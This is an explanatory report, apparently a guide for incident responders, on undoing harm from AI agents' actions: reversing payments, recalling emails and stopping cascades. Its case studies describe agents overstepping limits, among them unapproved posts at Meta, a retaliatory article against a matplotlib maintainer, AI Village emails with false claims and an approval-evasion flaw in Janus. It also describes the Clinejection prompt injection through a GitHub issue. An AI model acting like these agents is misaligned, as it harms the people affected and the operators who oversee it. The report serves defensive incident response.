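Few companies are likely to have anything like this yet. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works they surveyed, or about 6%. Probably even fewer would help with actions in other companies' systems, because the 27 include methods that only correct an agent's memory or undo an unfinished workflow. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored data was corrupted. The survey covers research rather than products, and much of it is about agents' memory, so it can't show what share of agents in use could reverse their actions.

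Most responders will therefore have to write the compensating steps themselves after stopping the agent and saving the evidence, but the theory still gives them a method for doing so.

1. List the actions that took effect, using the affected services' logs as well as the agent's. Include any whose outcome is unknown, and leave out work that was correct.
2. Note which actions relied on which, and plan to reverse the latest ones first.
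3. For each action, find the operation that reverses it and the details it needs. Cancelling an order needs the order number, which is usually in the supplier's reply to the agent.
4. Find someone with permission to run it, using an account that the agent never had.
5. Write down what must still be true for the step to be safe, and check it immediately before acting.
6. Try one case, look at the result in the affected service, and then do the rest.
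7. Record whether each step worked, failed or left something behind.

Step 5 prevents much of the harm described earlier. In a conference talk on sagas, Richardson (2017) recommends reading a value again before changing it and stopping if it has changed. Suppose the company wants to correct the 200 records that the accounts agent altered. For each one, it has the old value from a backup and the agent's value from the log. A script restores the old value only if the record still contains the agent's value. It corrects 185 records this way. Another six already have the old value, because staff noticed and fixed them. The remaining nine have a third value, which somebody must have entered since, so the script leaves them for a person to review. If the script crashes halfway, staff can run it again, because it skips records it has already corrected.

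The database has to check and change each record in a single operation. Otherwise, an employee could save a new value between the check and the change, and the script would overwrite it. The agent's values in the 185 corrected records may also have had effects elsewhere. If the warehouse packed an order using one of those values, somebody has to stop or fix that order separately.

While this work goes on, staff can mark the affected records as under correction. Richardson describes a similar flag for unfinished sagas. The flag can either lock a record or warn people to treat it with care. A warning is often enough, and it lets the company keep serving those customers.

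Undoing an order often takes more than one compensating action. If the supplier has shipped 30 of the 90 boxes, the company can cancel the other 60 and either return the 30 or sell them to someone else. The saga's formula doesn't allow for that choice, but a responder can take whichever option costs less.

A language model can help with step 3 by reading a service's documentation and suggesting the operation that reverses each action, much as RAC does. A person should check the suggestions and approve each step with its exact details. Arslan found that an early version of Janus tied approval to an attempt and not to its contents, so an agent could request approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while it waited, and use the approval for the larger sum.

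The records in step 7 matter because a failed compensation is easy to overlook. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made some compensating steps fail and switched off the labels that Atomix normally puts on unresolved effects. Atomix then reported all 600 transactions as clean, although 36 had left effects behind. With the labels on, its reports were always correct. A responder's list should likewise keep an order open until the supplier confirms the cancellation.

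## Can payments and trades made by an agent be reversed?

Payment systems had rules for taking money back long before agents began to use them. The rule that applies to an agent's payment depends on the type of payment and how far it has been processed.

### Authorisation, clearing and settlement

A card payment goes through three stages. In authorisation, the bank that issued the card approves the payment and sets the money aside. In clearing, the payer's and merchant's banks exchange the details and work out who owes what. In settlement, the money moves between the banks, often a day or more after authorisation.

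Before a card payment clears, the merchant can void it, which releases the money the bank had set aside. After it clears, the merchant can refund the money, or the cardholder can dispute the payment and the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant's side (a chargeback).

An ordinary bank transfer may wait in a queue for hours, during which the payer's bank can often cancel it. Instant transfers and cryptocurrency payments finish in seconds or minutes, so there is rarely time to cancel them.

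| Remedy | Who can start it | Time limit | Must the recipient agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card void | The merchant | Before the payment goes for clearing | Yes |
| Card refund | The merchant | Whatever the merchant's policy allows | Yes |
| Card chargeback | The cardholder, through the card issuer | 60 days from the first statement for billing errors on US consumer credit cards; card networks set their own limits | No, but the merchant can contest it |
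| US bank-transfer reversal | The payer or its bank | Five banking days after settlement | No, but the payee's bank can decline to process it |
| European bank-transfer recall | The payer's bank, sometimes at the payer's request | Depends on the reason | The payee's bank can refuse |
| Instant-transfer recall | The payer's bank | In Europe, a set number of days after the transfer | The payee's bank can refuse |
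| Cryptocurrency transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | None | Yes, unless a coin's issuer freezes it |

Most routine US bank transfers go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network. Under the rules of Nacha, the network's governing body, a reversal must be available to the payee's bank within five banking days of settlement. According to Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, the payer must also act within 24 hours of discovering the error. The payee must receive notice but doesn't have to agree. But Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns that the payee's bank need not process the reversal and may return it if the account is short of funds.

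The permitted reasons for reversing a payment are a bigger obstacle. Stockman Bank lists a wrong amount, a wrong account number, a duplicate and a wrong date. These cover an agent that pays an invoice twice, but probably not one that pays the correct amount to the correct account for something nobody approved.

In that case, the payer's bank can still ask the payee's bank to return the money. Since April 2025, the payee's bank has had to report the status of such a request within ten banking days, according to Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024). The payer can then at least find out whether to keep waiting.

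CFONB's *SEPA Credit Transfer Reversal AOS* (2025) describes a recall in the euro payments area (SEPA) as a request for a refund, which the payee's bank can refuse, and says the procedure takes a lot of manual work. For instant transfers, Oracle's *Recall of SEPA Instant Credit Transfer* lists three reasons for a recall: a duplicate payment, a technical problem or fraud. An agent's bad judgement doesn't clearly fit any of them. The US instant networks, FedNow and RTP, also treat payments as final, and the sender's bank can only ask for the money back.

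Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, offer the least protection. The x402 protocol lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins without human involvement, but it gives nobody a right to a reversal or chargeback, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Many issuers can freeze coins, but most will do so only if a court, the police or another authority requests it.

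### The accounts agent's three payments

Suppose the accounts agent from the earlier example paid its three unapproved invoices on Tuesday morning, one by card, one by ACH transfer and one in stablecoins, and staff found out at noon.

Responders should call the bank first, because the transfer may still be queued to go out that afternoon. After the cut-off, they can try a reversal if the payment contains an error for which reversals are permitted. Otherwise, they can ask for a return.

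Next, staff should ask the card merchant to void the charge. If the merchant refuses, the company can request a chargeback, but its case is weak if the merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Staff also need to track which remedy they have used for each payment, since a refund and a chargeback for the same invoice would repay the company twice.

The stablecoin payment was final before anyone noticed it. If the payee is a genuine supplier, staff can ask for the money back that afternoon or set it against a later invoice. If the payee may be a thief, staff need to contact the issuer and the police immediately, before dealing with even the bank transfer, because the thief can move the coins at any moment.

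### When the owner had given the agent permission

Many reversal rules are meant for processing errors and theft. A payment made by an agent that exceeded its instructions does not clearly fit either category, because the owner gave the agent the means to pay.

For US consumers, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, treats the legal position between a user and their bank as largely settled. It says that a user who gives an agent their credentials has authorised its transfers, even those outside its instructions. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) treats the position as less certain. It notes that the regulator's official interpretation is about people, such as a relative or co-worker who borrows a card, and that no regulator has said whether an AI agent counts as such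 a person.

Goodwin's reading is safer to plan around, because a user who relies on the other reading may have to pay for the agent's mistakes. Under the official interpretation, the cardholder stays liable until they tell the bank that the other person may no longer use the card. Revoking an agent's access should therefore include telling the bank, even if the agent has already stopped.

US credit card rules give consumers more scope to reverse a payment. Under Regulation Z, a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which could well cover an agent that exceeded its instructions. Even then, the consumer can dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss when such a dispute succeeds, and that some customers will dispute charges simply because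 they dislike what the agent chose.

The wholesale company has weaker rights because Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts. Its bank payments come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted. If the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith, a payment generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. The accounts agent used a valid key, so its payments would probably pass the bank's checks.

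Card networks are also holding the agent's owner responsible. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for anything an agent payment provider does. The rules add no dispute procedure for agents. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* argues that the existing process covers only whether the cardholder authorised the payment, which doesn't help when an agent stays within its budget but books the wrong flight.

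At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That would give providers a good reason to build in limits. But current US law doesn't settle who pays in a dispute between a user and the agent's provider. Goodwin expects the answer to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

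### What an agent payment protocol records

Google developed the AP2 protocol and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body, in April 2026. AP2 creates signed records, called mandates, of what a user allowed an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how mandates work when the user isn't present at the purchase.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. They contain limits, such as the permitted merchants and items, and the agent's public key, with which others can check its signature.
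2. The user reviews and approves them on a trusted screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent chooses something to buy, and the merchant signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for that order. A digest, or fingerprint, of the merchant's description ties both mandates to it.
5. The merchant checks the order against the user's limits, and the company that holds the user's card details checks the payment. Both use ordinary code for this.
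6. The merchant and its payment processor issue receipts that accept or reject the mandates.

In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the digests. If somebody changed the order after the agent signed, the digests no longer match.

Suppose a company allows its agent to spend up to $500 on printer paper at two named shops. If the agent tries to spend $4,000 at a third shop, the checks should reject the purchase before any money moves. If the agent spends $480 on the wrong size of paper at a permitted shop, and the limits didn't mention size, the mandates will be evidence that the company allowed the purchase. AP2 would therefore help the company most when the agent clearly broke a limit, and otherwise it may help the merchant.

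The mandates also can't show whether the agent understood the user. The agent drafts them after working out what the user wants, and a user in a hurry may approve a draft that contains a mistake. TinyFish argues that disputes need evidence of what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted it. Responders should therefore save the conversation along with the mandates, and do so early, because AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how to retrieve them.

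### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trades are often harder to undo than purchases because the other party may have resold the shares within seconds. The classic example of runaway automated trading, which involved no AI, happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the SEC, sets out findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

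Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to orders, that had once switched the old code on.

When the market opened, flagged orders activated the old code on the eighth server. Knight had earlier moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. It made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

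Knight's staff could have caught the problem before the market opened, when the company's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning an error in the old code. The company hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

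While the orders continued, Knight's technology team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also held the old code, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so all seven began to malfunction like the eighth. Going back to an earlier version is dangerous when other systems have already changed to suit the new one, even though it is a natural first repair. Knight would have done better to disconnect the program from the market before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

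By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It could undo these positions only by trading again at market prices. It lost more than $460 million, or about 7% of the combined positions, and paid another $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

US exchanges can cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far from the market price, but not merely because the trade was unintended. A party generally has 30 minutes after the trade to request a review, although an exchange can also start one itself. Knight's orders ran for 45 minutes, so the deadline for requesting a review of the first trades passed before the last ones took place.

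In 2012, when an event affected 20 or more stocks, a trade also normally had to be at least 30% away from a reference price to be cancelled. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. The SEC's order identifies 37 of the 154 stocks as having moved by more than 10%, so most of Knight's trades were well below the 30% threshold.

This was harsh on Knight, but cancelling all the trades would have harmed people who had traded in good faith. Some investors had got better prices than they otherwise would have, some had got worse ones, and many had probably made further trades based on the result. The same rule would be hard on a company whose agent buys a million shares instead of a thousand near the market price, because a trade of the wrong size at a normal price usually stands.

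### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away far more money than it apparently intended. According to ForkLog, the agent's developer, Nik Pash, gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token with the agent's name and directed the fees to its wallet.

A user on X asked the agent for a small sum, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of the token, about 52 million units. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts the transfer at 1,000 times the intended amount and values it at about $250,000, which implies an intended gift of about $250.

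The details are less certain than those of the Knight case. Sikder's article relies on other news outlets, and The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) gives a much higher value. It also attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's memory of its balance but left its wallet intact, so that the agent mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase.

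The transfer appears not to have been reversed. Pash couldn't ask a bank for a chargeback, so the tokens would come back only if the recipient chose to return them. The agent kept giving people smaller amounts. If a separate program had controlled the wallet and capped each transfer at, say, $500, it would have blocked the large payment whichever explanation is correct.

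## What can be done about messages and data already sent?

Responders can't undo what someone learned from reading a message, whereas a bank can sometimes return a payment. They can still limit how many people read the message, correct its errors and withdraw any promises in it. Which of these matters most depends on the harm.

A confidential disclosure does harm because people learn something they shouldn't, so responders try to remove copies before anyone opens them and to limit what readers do with the information. Deleting a false or damaging statement doesn't change the minds of people who have already read and believed it, so a correction has to reach them. The company has to withdraw an unauthorised commitment, such as an offer to buy goods, before somebody accepts it or relies on it.

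A single email can disclose data, make a false claim and make a promise. Suppose the email in which the accounts agent sent the price list to 40 suppliers also wrongly said that one of them had failed a safety inspection, and promised each supplier a 12-month contract. A correction sent to all 40 would repeat the accusation to people who had never seen it.

### Removing the copies

The most reliable technical measure is to delay messages before they leave. Gmail's Undo Send option holds a message for up to 30 seconds, but an agent that sends through Gmail's programming interface bypasses it. A company can set a longer delay on its own mail server. Suppose the accounts agent sent its 40 emails at a steady rate over ten minutes, and the server held each one for five minutes. Staff who froze the queue at the end of the ten minutes would have stopped the last 20. The delay would also make every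 legitimate email five minutes late.

An organisation can recall a sent message only from mailboxes it controls. Microsoft's recall feature, for example, can remove a message from mailboxes in the sender's organisation, but not from another company's. With older versions of Outlook, an outside recipient may get a note saying that the sender would like to recall the message, which may well prompt them to open it.

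A shared link is much easier to withdraw than an attached file. The file behind a link stays on the sender's server, so turning off the link blocks anyone who hasn't opened it yet, though it doesn't remove downloads or screenshots. The server's log may show who has opened the link, but some mail systems open links automatically to check for malware, so an entry doesn't always mean that a person did. An attachment is copied to every recipient's mailbox, where the sender can't disable it.

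If the deployer controls the account an agent used to publish something, it should delete the post directly. Otherwise, it has to ask the site's host, which will usually want to know which rule or law the post breaks. The best-known US takedown procedure covers only copyright, so it doesn't help with a false statement. After the page is gone, a search engine may show an old extract until it checks the page again, and a web archive may keep a full copy. The deployer has to send a separate request to each. It makes sense to remove the original first, because a search engine or archive could otherwise copy it again. On code-hosting sites such as GitHub, deleting a file leaves its earlier versions in the project's history.

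If the message contained a password or key, responders should replace it even if they have deleted the message, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Once the service rejects the old password or key, any remaining copies are useless.

Leaving the clean-up to the agent is risky. In one of the 11 case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent trying to protect confidential information had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email client completely, without properly checking that the information was gone.

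### Asking the recipients

A good notice to outside recipients identifies the message by its time and subject without repeating its contents. It asks the recipient to delete the message without reading it, to name anyone they forwarded it to, and to confirm by a set time. If the message contained personal data, the time limit for reporting a breach may already be running.

The company cannot be sure that a recipient's confirmation is true, and a supplier that has found its competitors' prices has a reason to keep them. But the notice also has legal effect. Under US federal trade secrets law, a person who learned a secret through an accident or mistake can become liable for using it once they know, or have reason to know, what happened. The owner's protection is weaker if the recipient had already materially changed their position by then, so an hour's delay in sending the notice can matter.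 The law covers only information that its owner took reasonable measures to keep secret. A confidentiality clause in a supplier's contract may give the company stronger rights.

US courts have detailed rules for legal advice that one side in a lawsuit sends to the other by mistake. Communications between a lawyer and a client are generally privileged, which means that an opponent can't use them, but disclosing them can waive the privilege. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a disclosure in a federal proceeding doesn't waive it if three conditions hold:

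- the disclosure was inadvertent
- the holder had taken reasonable steps to prevent it
- the holder promptly took reasonable steps to put it right

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) sets the clawback procedure. A recipient notified of a privilege claim must promptly return, set aside or destroy the material and any copies. It must not use or disclose the material until the court or the parties resolve the claim, and it must take reasonable steps to retrieve anything it had already passed on.

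A company that lets an agent send unreviewed email from a folder of legal advice may struggle to meet the second condition. Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can avoid this problem by ordering in advance that disclosures connected with the case do not waive any protection. These rules would not protect the price list, which isn't legal advice and went out as ordinary business mail. The duty to retrieve copies already passed on is still a useful model for a request in any notice.

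### The accounts agent's 40 emails, hour by hour

The agent sends its emails, with the price list attached, from 14:00 until an employee stops it at 14:10. Three of the suppliers are sister companies on the wholesale company's own mail system, so staff can recall the copies sent to those three.

| Time | What happens | Removed or deleted unopened | Opened | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Staff stop the agent | 0 | 0 | 40 |
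| 14:15 | A recall removes three copies, one of which somebody has opened | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| 14:30 | Staff send a notice to the other 37 suppliers and the one that opened its copy | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| 17:00 | 34 of those 38 suppliers have replied | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| 09:00 next day | Staff phone the last four | 27 | 12 | 1 |

The 14:30 notice says that an automated system sent the email by mistake and that nothing in it is an offer or commitment. This withdraws the promised contracts without describing them. The company can't wait for replies before sending the notice, because it can generally withdraw an offer only until the other side accepts. If one supplier accepted at 14:25, the company may be bound, provided the supplier reasonably believed that the agent had authority to make the offer. Staff should tell that supplier about the mistake at once and bring in a lawyer.

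The notice doesn't mention the safety inspection, because most recipients haven't read about it. Staff separately phone the supplier concerned. By 17:00, they know that 12 suppliers opened the email and that three of them forwarded it to a total of seven other people. At 17:15, they send all 19 a correction that states what was false and what the inspection found.

Three of the last four suppliers have deleted the email unopened. The fourth address is a mailing list with 60 members. Its owner removes the email from the list's archive and sends the correction to the same 60 people. As many as 79 people may have seen the prices, and about three-quarters of them got the email through that list. Staff had the addresses at 14:10, so they should have looked for mailing lists first and phoned their owners that afternoon. If the agent had sent a link instead of an attachment, staff could have disabled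 it at 14:15 without anyone else's cooperation, which would have kept the prices from everyone who hadn't yet opened it.

### Meta's forum answer

A message can also do harm when somebody follows its advice. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent also posted its answer there without approval, and the advice was inaccurate.

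A second employee followed it. For almost two hours, employees could see sensitive company and user data without authorisation, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company confirmed the exposure to Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, but said that "no user data was mishandled". There is no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made any of the data public.

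A Meta spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Panic Stations* said that the agent did nothing except answer a question and that the employee knew it was a bot. That is fair as a description of the technical change, because a person made it, but posting the answer was itself an action that nobody had approved. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues, so the advice may not have been the only cause of the incident.

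This kind of exposure is easier to contain than the price list, because everyone who could see the data worked for Meta. A company in that position can check its access logs and question its staff. But closing the access doesn't correct the advice, and the next person who finds it could repeat the mistake. Marking such a post as wrong is better than deleting it without comment, because people who have already copied the steps also need to know.

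### The article about a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had closed the agent's proposed code change because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) is the agent's own account of what followed. The agent researched Shambaugh's past contributions, accused him of hypocrisy in an article, and linked to the article from the closed proposal. By its account, about two hours passed between submitting the code and this attack. It saved the article in two folders of its website, so anyone removing it would have had to check both, and described the article as a "permanent public record".

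In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator, who remains anonymous, left it running for six days after the article appeared. The operator says they never ordered the attack and responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions.

The agent soon published an apology, but the article stayed up, according to Shambaugh. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that the article was later removed. Both accounts can be true if the removal came well after the apology. The agent's companion post, which names Shambaugh and links to the article, has remained online.

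Shambaugh acted much faster than the operator and spent hours that same day writing a public reply. The reply probably brought the agent's article many more readers. He was still right to publish it, because the agent had already posted a link to the article where his fellow developers would see it, and without a reply they would have had only the agent's version.

A reply doesn't reach everyone who sees the original, though. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its article. This is a rough count by the person the article attacked, but it suggests that a correction works best on the same page as the false statement, where only the operator could have put one.

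The news coverage then needed correcting too. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article, though an archived copy survives. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why the article was retracted. Some readers had already taken the vague explanation to mean that the attack was in doubt.

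He also asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because he wanted a public record of what it had done. Responders should therefore ask the person harmed by an article before requesting its removal.

### The AI Village emails

In the AI Village experiment, a nonprofit called Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that in late 2025, the experiment's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks, and that most contained false claims. One agent wrote that the charity Heifer International had approved the agents' benefits-screening tool and was deploying it globally, although Heifer had turned it down.

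The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone, which makes a correction much easier. The organisers could use the bounced messages to work out which emails had arrived, then write to those recipients and to Heifer, whose name the agents had misused.

In December, the agents' new goal was to do random acts of kindness. They sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails, according to the project's own timeline, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). On Christmas Day, an agent sent one to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious. The log in Willison's *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) shows that the agent sent the email about six minutes after reporting that it had found his address.

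The harm in that email was the unwanted message itself, which no recall or correction could undo. It disclosed no secret and made no promise. Two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. AI Digest puts their complaints at 18:10 on 25 December, but according to the log, the agent emailed van Rossum at 18:28 UTC. The earlier time is probably a mistake in the timeline, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

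At 18:00 the next day, about 23 hours after the email to Pike, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Within 40 minutes, they also had to ban code proposals and comments on GitHub, which the agents had begun preparing instead. Both bans were instructions to the models. Willison first thought disabling the email accounts would be better, but then realised that the agents could have registered new ones elsewhere.

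Much of the correspondence is still public. The email to Pike included a notice that the project publishes all conversations with its agents by default, and the timeline quotes the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum. A responder at such a project should collect replies at a private address, because a recipient who describes a leaked document in a reply could otherwise make its contents public.

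It makes more sense to answer the people who complained and publish a single explanation for the rest, because an apology from the agents to everyone on the list would have been one more unsolicited email. Abramov, for example, had asked for confirmation that the agent had raised the problem with the other agents. The explanation should name the organisation that runs the agents, because the email to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5" and some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

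## How are chain reactions between automated systems stopped?

An agent's message often goes to another program, which may act on it within seconds. By the time a correction arrives, that program may have placed orders or sent other messages, and systems at other companies may be acting on those. Stopping the chain reaction means dealing with systems that are working normally and belong to people who don't yet know about the incident.

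### How one system's output triggers another

Programs trigger each other in several common ways. With a webhook, a service sends a message to another company's program whenever something happens, such as a new payment. An agent that watches a shared inbox may treat every new email as a task, whether a person or a program wrote it. In a code pipeline, a change to a project's files starts programs that test, build and release the software. Once the new version reaches a package registry, machines that update automatically may install it. Agents can also give tasks directly to other agents.

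Suppose the accounts agent from the earlier example mistakenly emails a supplier that a customer needs 900 boxes instead of 90. The supplier's ordering agent buys cardboard from a mill and books a haulier. The mill's system orders more pulp. The haulier's system emails a delivery notice to the wholesale company, where another program misreads it as a new request and orders 900 more boxes from the supplier. The accounts agent isn't part of this loop, so the orders can continue long after an employee has shut it down.

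The order in each company's log looks normal. The wholesale company can phone the supplier to warn it, but may not know that the mill exists, so the supplier has to warn the mill.

### A simple model

Suppose each action triggers r further actions on average, and controls block a share c of them. Each action then leads to r(1 − c) new ones. If that number is below 1, the cascade dies out, and the expected total, including the first action, is

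1 + r(1 − c) + [r(1 − c)]² + … = 1/(1 − r(1 − c)).

Controls can stop a cascade without blocking every triggered action. If each action triggers an average of r = 1.5 others, and controls block a fraction c of those, the average falls to r(1 − c). Blocking half brings it to 0.75, and the expected total is four actions, including the first. Blocking only a fifth brings it to 1.2, so the cascade can keep growing. The threshold is c = 1 − 1/r, which is one third in this case.

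When r(1 − c) is above 1, a cascade can grow but may still die out, because the first action may trigger nothing. If the number of triggered actions follows a Poisson distribution, a cascade with r(1 − c) = 1.2 dies out about 69% of the time. The chance that ten such cascades, started independently, all die out is only about 2%, so one harmless test run is weak evidence that a set-up is safe.

Responders have more time when each round of actions takes longer. If each action triggers an average of 1.2 others, the number of new actions doubles about every four rounds. That takes about 40 seconds if each round takes ten seconds, but four days if each round waits for a daily approval. An approval step therefore slows the chain reaction even if staff approve almost everything.

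The model assumes that every action has the same average effect, that actions trigger others independently, that there is always something left to trigger, and that a blocked action triggers nothing. Real cascades eventually run out of money, stock or machines. The assumption about blocked actions is the most dangerous, because programs often retry. If a control blocks half of all requests at random and senders retry each blocked request up to twice, only one request in eight stays blocked. This raises r(1 − c) from 0.75 to about 1.3, so a cascade that should have ended after about four actions can grow.

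### Which controls work between companies

A software circuit breaker stops one program from calling another after a set number of failures or suspicious requests. After a pause, it lets a trial request through and resumes normal traffic if that succeeds. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. Each system can also increase a message's hop count before passing it on, so a later system can discard a message that has been passed on too many times.

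A loop marker labels a message as automatic. In email, the marker is the "Auto-Submitted" header, and automatic reply programs are not supposed to answer messages that carry it. Responders can also pause a queue, so that its tasks are held but not run, or send dependent systems a quarantine notice, which is an instruction to stop relying on an agent.

| Control | Does it work between companies? | Main weakness |
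|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Yes, each company can cut its own connections | It doesn't recall requests that the other side has accepted |
| Rate limit | Yes, the receiver can enforce it alone | Harmful requests within the limit still get through |
| Hop count | Only if every system passes the number on | It limits the length of a chain but not its width |
| Loop marker | Often in email, rarely elsewhere | An agent that writes a new message may leave it out |
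| Paused queue | Only if the queue's owner agrees | Held tasks may all run at once when the queue restarts |
| Quarantine notice | Only if the other company receives it and acts on it | It may arrive after the cascade has passed |

With r = 1.5 and no other controls, a limit of three hops keeps the expected total to about eight actions. But if an agent emails 40 companies and each of their agents emails 40 more, two hops produce 1,641 actions. Hop counts also work poorly with agents. The supplier's ordering agent writes a new order instead of forwarding the email it received, so the count restarts at zero unless someone designed the agent to carry the count over.

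Between companies, the safest limit is one the receiver enforces, because it doesn't rely on the sender. If the supplier had held for review any automatic order exceeding twice a customer's usual quantity, a person would probably have questioned the 900 boxes before anyone bought cardboard.

Cutting off an agent can also cause new failures. Programs that depend on it may retry until they overload another service, or may abandon a task halfway. A safe fallback, such as holding orders for a person, reduces both risks. Programs should also wait longer after each failed attempt and vary the wait randomly, so that thousands of them don't retry in the same second. Staff should remove the faulty agent's tasks from a paused queue before restarting it, then release the rest gradually. AWS recommends testing the containment procedure every quarter and requiring more than one person to approve an agent's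 return.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers added an AI bot, running on Claude, to answer issues, the problem reports that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how instructions planted in an issue could make the bot run commands. The bot's workflow also shared stored files with the pipeline that published new versions, so an intruder could move from the workflow to the pipeline and steal Cline's publishing credentials.

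| Time in 2026 (UTC for 17 February) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reported the flaw privately. Three later attempts to reach Cline produced nothing but a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan published the flaw. Cline removed the bot, stopped the publishing pipeline from using the stored files, and replaced credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person told Khan that they had Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan told Cline |
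| 11 February | Cline replied that it had revoked every earlier publishing token |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone used a Cline token to publish version 2.3.0 on npm, a package registry |
| 17 February, 11:40 | The security company StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, and it also revoked the right token |

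Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. Removing the bot prevented further attacks through it, but whoever held the stolen token no longer needed the bot. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February, but this didn't show that the token had stopped working. A harmless test of the old token would have exposed the mistake, and the anonymous warning gave Cline a good reason to run one.

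The intruder probably got in through the bot, but nobody has proved it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the publishing pipeline between 31 January and 3 February and considers the bot the most obvious route.

The only change in version 2.3.0 of Cline was a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. If Cline had withdrawn the release when StepSecurity's system flagged it, there would have been about 120, assuming a steady rate. Cline sensibly published a clean version before dealing with the bad one, because npm normally installs the newest version. Deprecation only adds a warning, and Plate (2026) found in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that the bad version could still be downloaded.

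Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so OSV's security advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), told users to uninstall it separately. Likhith warns that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access to a machine. But Plate found that the postinstall script did not install or start that service, and considers replacing credentials unnecessary. Plate's assessment fits the evidence better, since the script contained only a command to install OpenClaw.

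In this cascade, one release led to thousands of installations, which apparently triggered nothing further. The cascade ended because the added program did little by itself, not because a control stopped it. A script that stole developers' publishing credentials could have also spread through their packages.

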